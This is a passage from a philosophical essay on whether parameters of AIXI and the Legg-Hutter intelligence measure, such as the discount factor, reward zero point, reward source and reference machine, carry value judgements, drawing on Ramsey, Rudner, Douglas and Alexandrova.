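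Ramsey distinguished discounting enjoyment, which is called pure time preference, from discounting money. Someone who can lend at 5 per cent interest is equally pleased with £100 now and £105 in a year, however important they think future enjoyment is. In AIXI, reward plays the role of enjoyment because it is what the agent ultimately tries to obtain, so AIXI's discount function is a pure time preference unless it represents something else.

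The discount factor α could represent a belief about survival, as in Hutter's argument for geometric discounting. Suppose two designers agree that an agent has a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving each cycle. One sets α = 0.999, which matches that probability. The other sets α = 0.9 and needs a further reason. That choice concerns means if the reason is that planning far ahead takes too much computing power, but it expresses a value if the reason is that later rewards matter less.

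Using the survival argument to justify discounting can also count the same danger twice. In AIXI, missing probability already represents death. If an environment has a 10 per cent chance of ending in each cycle, then even without discounting, a reward t cycles away is worth 0.9ᵗ of its amount. A designer who adds a discount factor of α = 0.9 to account for the same danger reduces that to 0.81ᵗ.

Many philosophers and economists agree with Ramsey that pure time preference is wrong. Curing a headache does the same good in any year. Suppose a person could live in this century or the next, their life would be slightly better in the next, and the choice would affect no one else. Living later seems better, but at Ramsey's rate of 0.7 per cent a year, the later life would have to be about twice as good to count as an improvement.

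One objection is that equal treatment demands too much of people alive now. In Ramsey's example, a family with an income of £500 should save about £300, which he admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest. The economist Kenneth Arrow later calculated that, under plausible assumptions, treating all generations equally would require people to save over two thirds of their income. Some of Ramsey's defenders reply that extra income is worth less to future people if they are richer, which reduces the required saving without any time preference.

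Critics also argue that people may favour their own generation, as they may favour friends and family. Defenders of equal treatment reply that this concerns what morality requires of people and doesn't show that a later person's happiness is worth less.

A more technical argument for discounting is that welfare summed over an infinite future may have no finite total. AIXI has the same problem, since its discount weights must have a finite sum. But an extremely small discount rate solves it, for example by setting α = 1 − 10^(−100), so the need for a finite sum cannot justify α = 0.9.

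Ramsey used a constant discount rate to avoid the kind of reversal that hyperbolic discounting produces, here between generations. If people in 1928 discounted the next fifty years more steeply than the years after that, they would disagree with people in 2000 about how to compare enjoyments in 2000 and 2050, even if both groups had the same attitude to delay.

Two people can agree on every fact about growth, interest and survival and still disagree about how much future people count. The discount function therefore expresses a moral value when rewards measure what happens to people. If an agent managing nuclear waste uses a discount factor of α = 0.97 per year, harm to people a century from now counts about a twentieth as much as the same harm today. The same discount has no such significance if the rewards are points in a video game.

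### The zero point and source of reward

Multiplying every reward by 10 never changes AIXI's policy, so the choice of reward unit expresses no value. But when missing probability is interpreted as the chance of death, the choice of zero point can determine whether AIXI prefers to idle forever or shut itself down. Two designers could agree that a shutdown would end the interaction and still disagree about whether idling is better than shutting down, so their choice of zero point expresses a value.

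A designer could also choose negative rewards so that an agent shuts itself down if it becomes dangerously capable, as Martin and colleagues considered. That reason is also a value judgement, but it concerns people's safety and does not require the designer to think that the agent's existence is bad. If the probabilities always add up to one, the choice of zero point is as harmless as the choice of unit.

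The source of reward is the clearest example of a choice that carries values. A hospital could base an agent's reward on patients' survival, on how well patients say they feel, or on the hospital's income. Managers who agreed on exactly what the agent would do under each option could still disagree about which to choose, because the choice sets the agent's goal. AIXI's definition doesn't specify a source of reward, so whoever puts an agent to use makes this value judgment.

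The Legg-Hutter measure includes every computable way of assigning rewards, but it still favours some by giving more weight to goals that are easier to program. If it takes 100 more bits to reward fair treatment of patients than to reward short waiting times in the same hospital, fairness gets 2^(−100) times the weight of short waiting times. By the test, this weighting has influence but doesn't carry a value, as long as the evaluator's reason for preferring short programs has nothing to do with how important short waiting times are. An evaluator who defended the weights by saying that simple goals matter more would be making a value judgement.

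### The objectivist case

Objectivists would deny that the prior has anything to do with concern. On their view, which Genewein and colleagues share, the prior follows from first principles, above all Occam's razor. A rational agent would then have the universal prior because it wants accurate beliefs.

The weak point of this view is the choice of language for measuring simplicity. Dai adds that a prior is supposed to represent total ignorance, yet anyone who inspected a universal prior could work out which machine its designer used. Dai asks, "Where did that information come from?" One could answer that evolution has built useful information into human genes, but Dai replies that if evolution works like Bayesian learning, it needs a starting prior too.

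Matolcsi raises another problem from Dai. Suppose aliens who had always proved trustworthy and benevolent told us they had a device that could determine whether any program ever finishes. Solomonoff's prior covers only computable universes, which cannot contain such a device, so it starts with the strong assumption that their claim has a probability of zero.

Still, the objectivist can reasonably deny that a prior expresses a value just because no proof selects it. Two seismologists with little data can disagree about the chance of a rare earthquake and care equally about the people it would harm. Subjective Bayesians hold that rationality requires only consistent beliefs. Even on their view, *Testing for Priors* points out, people are often unsure which prior best represents their own beliefs, and the paper develops a method to help them find one. If they can look for such a prior, they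 are not simply choosing whichever one they like.

### Relative scores and units

Relativists think that asking how intelligent an agent is without naming a machine is like asking which city is nearest without saying from where. Leike and Hutter take this view when they call AIXI a relative theory of intelligence. Once someone has fixed the machine, the discount and the other parameters, the score is as objective as any other mathematical fact. An evaluator's reason for choosing a machine may express a value, even though relativism doesn't imply that the score does. Alexander and Hutter, for example, suggest choosing a machine that makes chess easy to program, which is sensible for someone who wants to know how well agents play chess.

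Changing the machine can reverse a ranking, while converting metres to feet never changes which of two planks is longer. Conventionalists compare the choice of machine to the choice between metres and feet, but that comparison fits only choices such as the size of the reward unit and the names of the actions.

A better version of conventionalism compares the machine to an agreed standard, such as the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. With a fixed basket, everyone calculates the same figure, but someone still has to decide whose costs it should reflect. A basket with more rent and fewer flights, for example, tracks tenants' costs better. Similarly, researchers who all use Legg and Veness's BF machine can compare their results, but their agreement doesn't show that the scores measure the abilities people want to know about.

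### Intelligence as an evaluative concept

Philosophers of science have argued that values can enter research even when nobody chooses a conclusion because they like it. Richard Rudner made one such argument, known as the argument from inductive risk, in 1953. He wrote that no amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison takes stronger evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

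Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. An evaluator of AI systems could likewise report a score and let someone else decide whether a system is safe to release. But Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that scientists also risk error earlier in their work, when they choose methods and describe data. In studies of dioxin's effects on rats, for example, pathologists disagreed about which liver slides showed cancer. Counting more borderline slides as cancerous protects the public better but may lead to needless regulation.

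An evaluator has to make these choices before there is any score. In Legg and Veness's test, the approximation of AIXI ranked highest in long episodes but lost its lead in short ones. An evaluator who mainly worries about overlooking a dangerous ability has a reason to use long episodes, while one who has to choose a system that learns quickly has a reason to use short ones. They can agree about every result and still prefer different tests because they want to avoid different mistakes.

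Anna Alexandrova, who works on the science of well-being, calls a claim "mixed" if it is empirical but one of its terms presupposes a value judgement. "Commuting lowers well-being" is an example, because testing it requires a view about what makes a life go well. "This agent is more intelligent than that one" might be a mixed claim too. Stephen Cave points out that people used supposed differences in intelligence to justify colonial rule and eugenics. In his view, the word still suggests that the more intelligent deserve more power.

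Defenders of the Legg-Hutter measure can answer that it doesn't depend on whether an agent's goals are good. An agent that excels at causing harm can score as highly as one that excels at preventing it, so a high score doesn't imply approval. The history of a concept also doesn't show that a particular formula contains the values of people who once used the word. And someone who rejects a reference machine on which doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy may be relying only on the ordinary meaning of "intelligence".

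This answer works best while the score remains a theoretical quantity. If a government used it to decide which systems may run a power grid, the weights would determine which abilities count towards permission, and people could reasonably disagree about the weights for moral reasons. Alexandrova allows mixed claims in science, but recommends that researchers make the value judgements explicit and let the people affected help examine them. For an intelligence test, that would mean publishing the reasons for the chosen machine, horizon and reward along with the scores.
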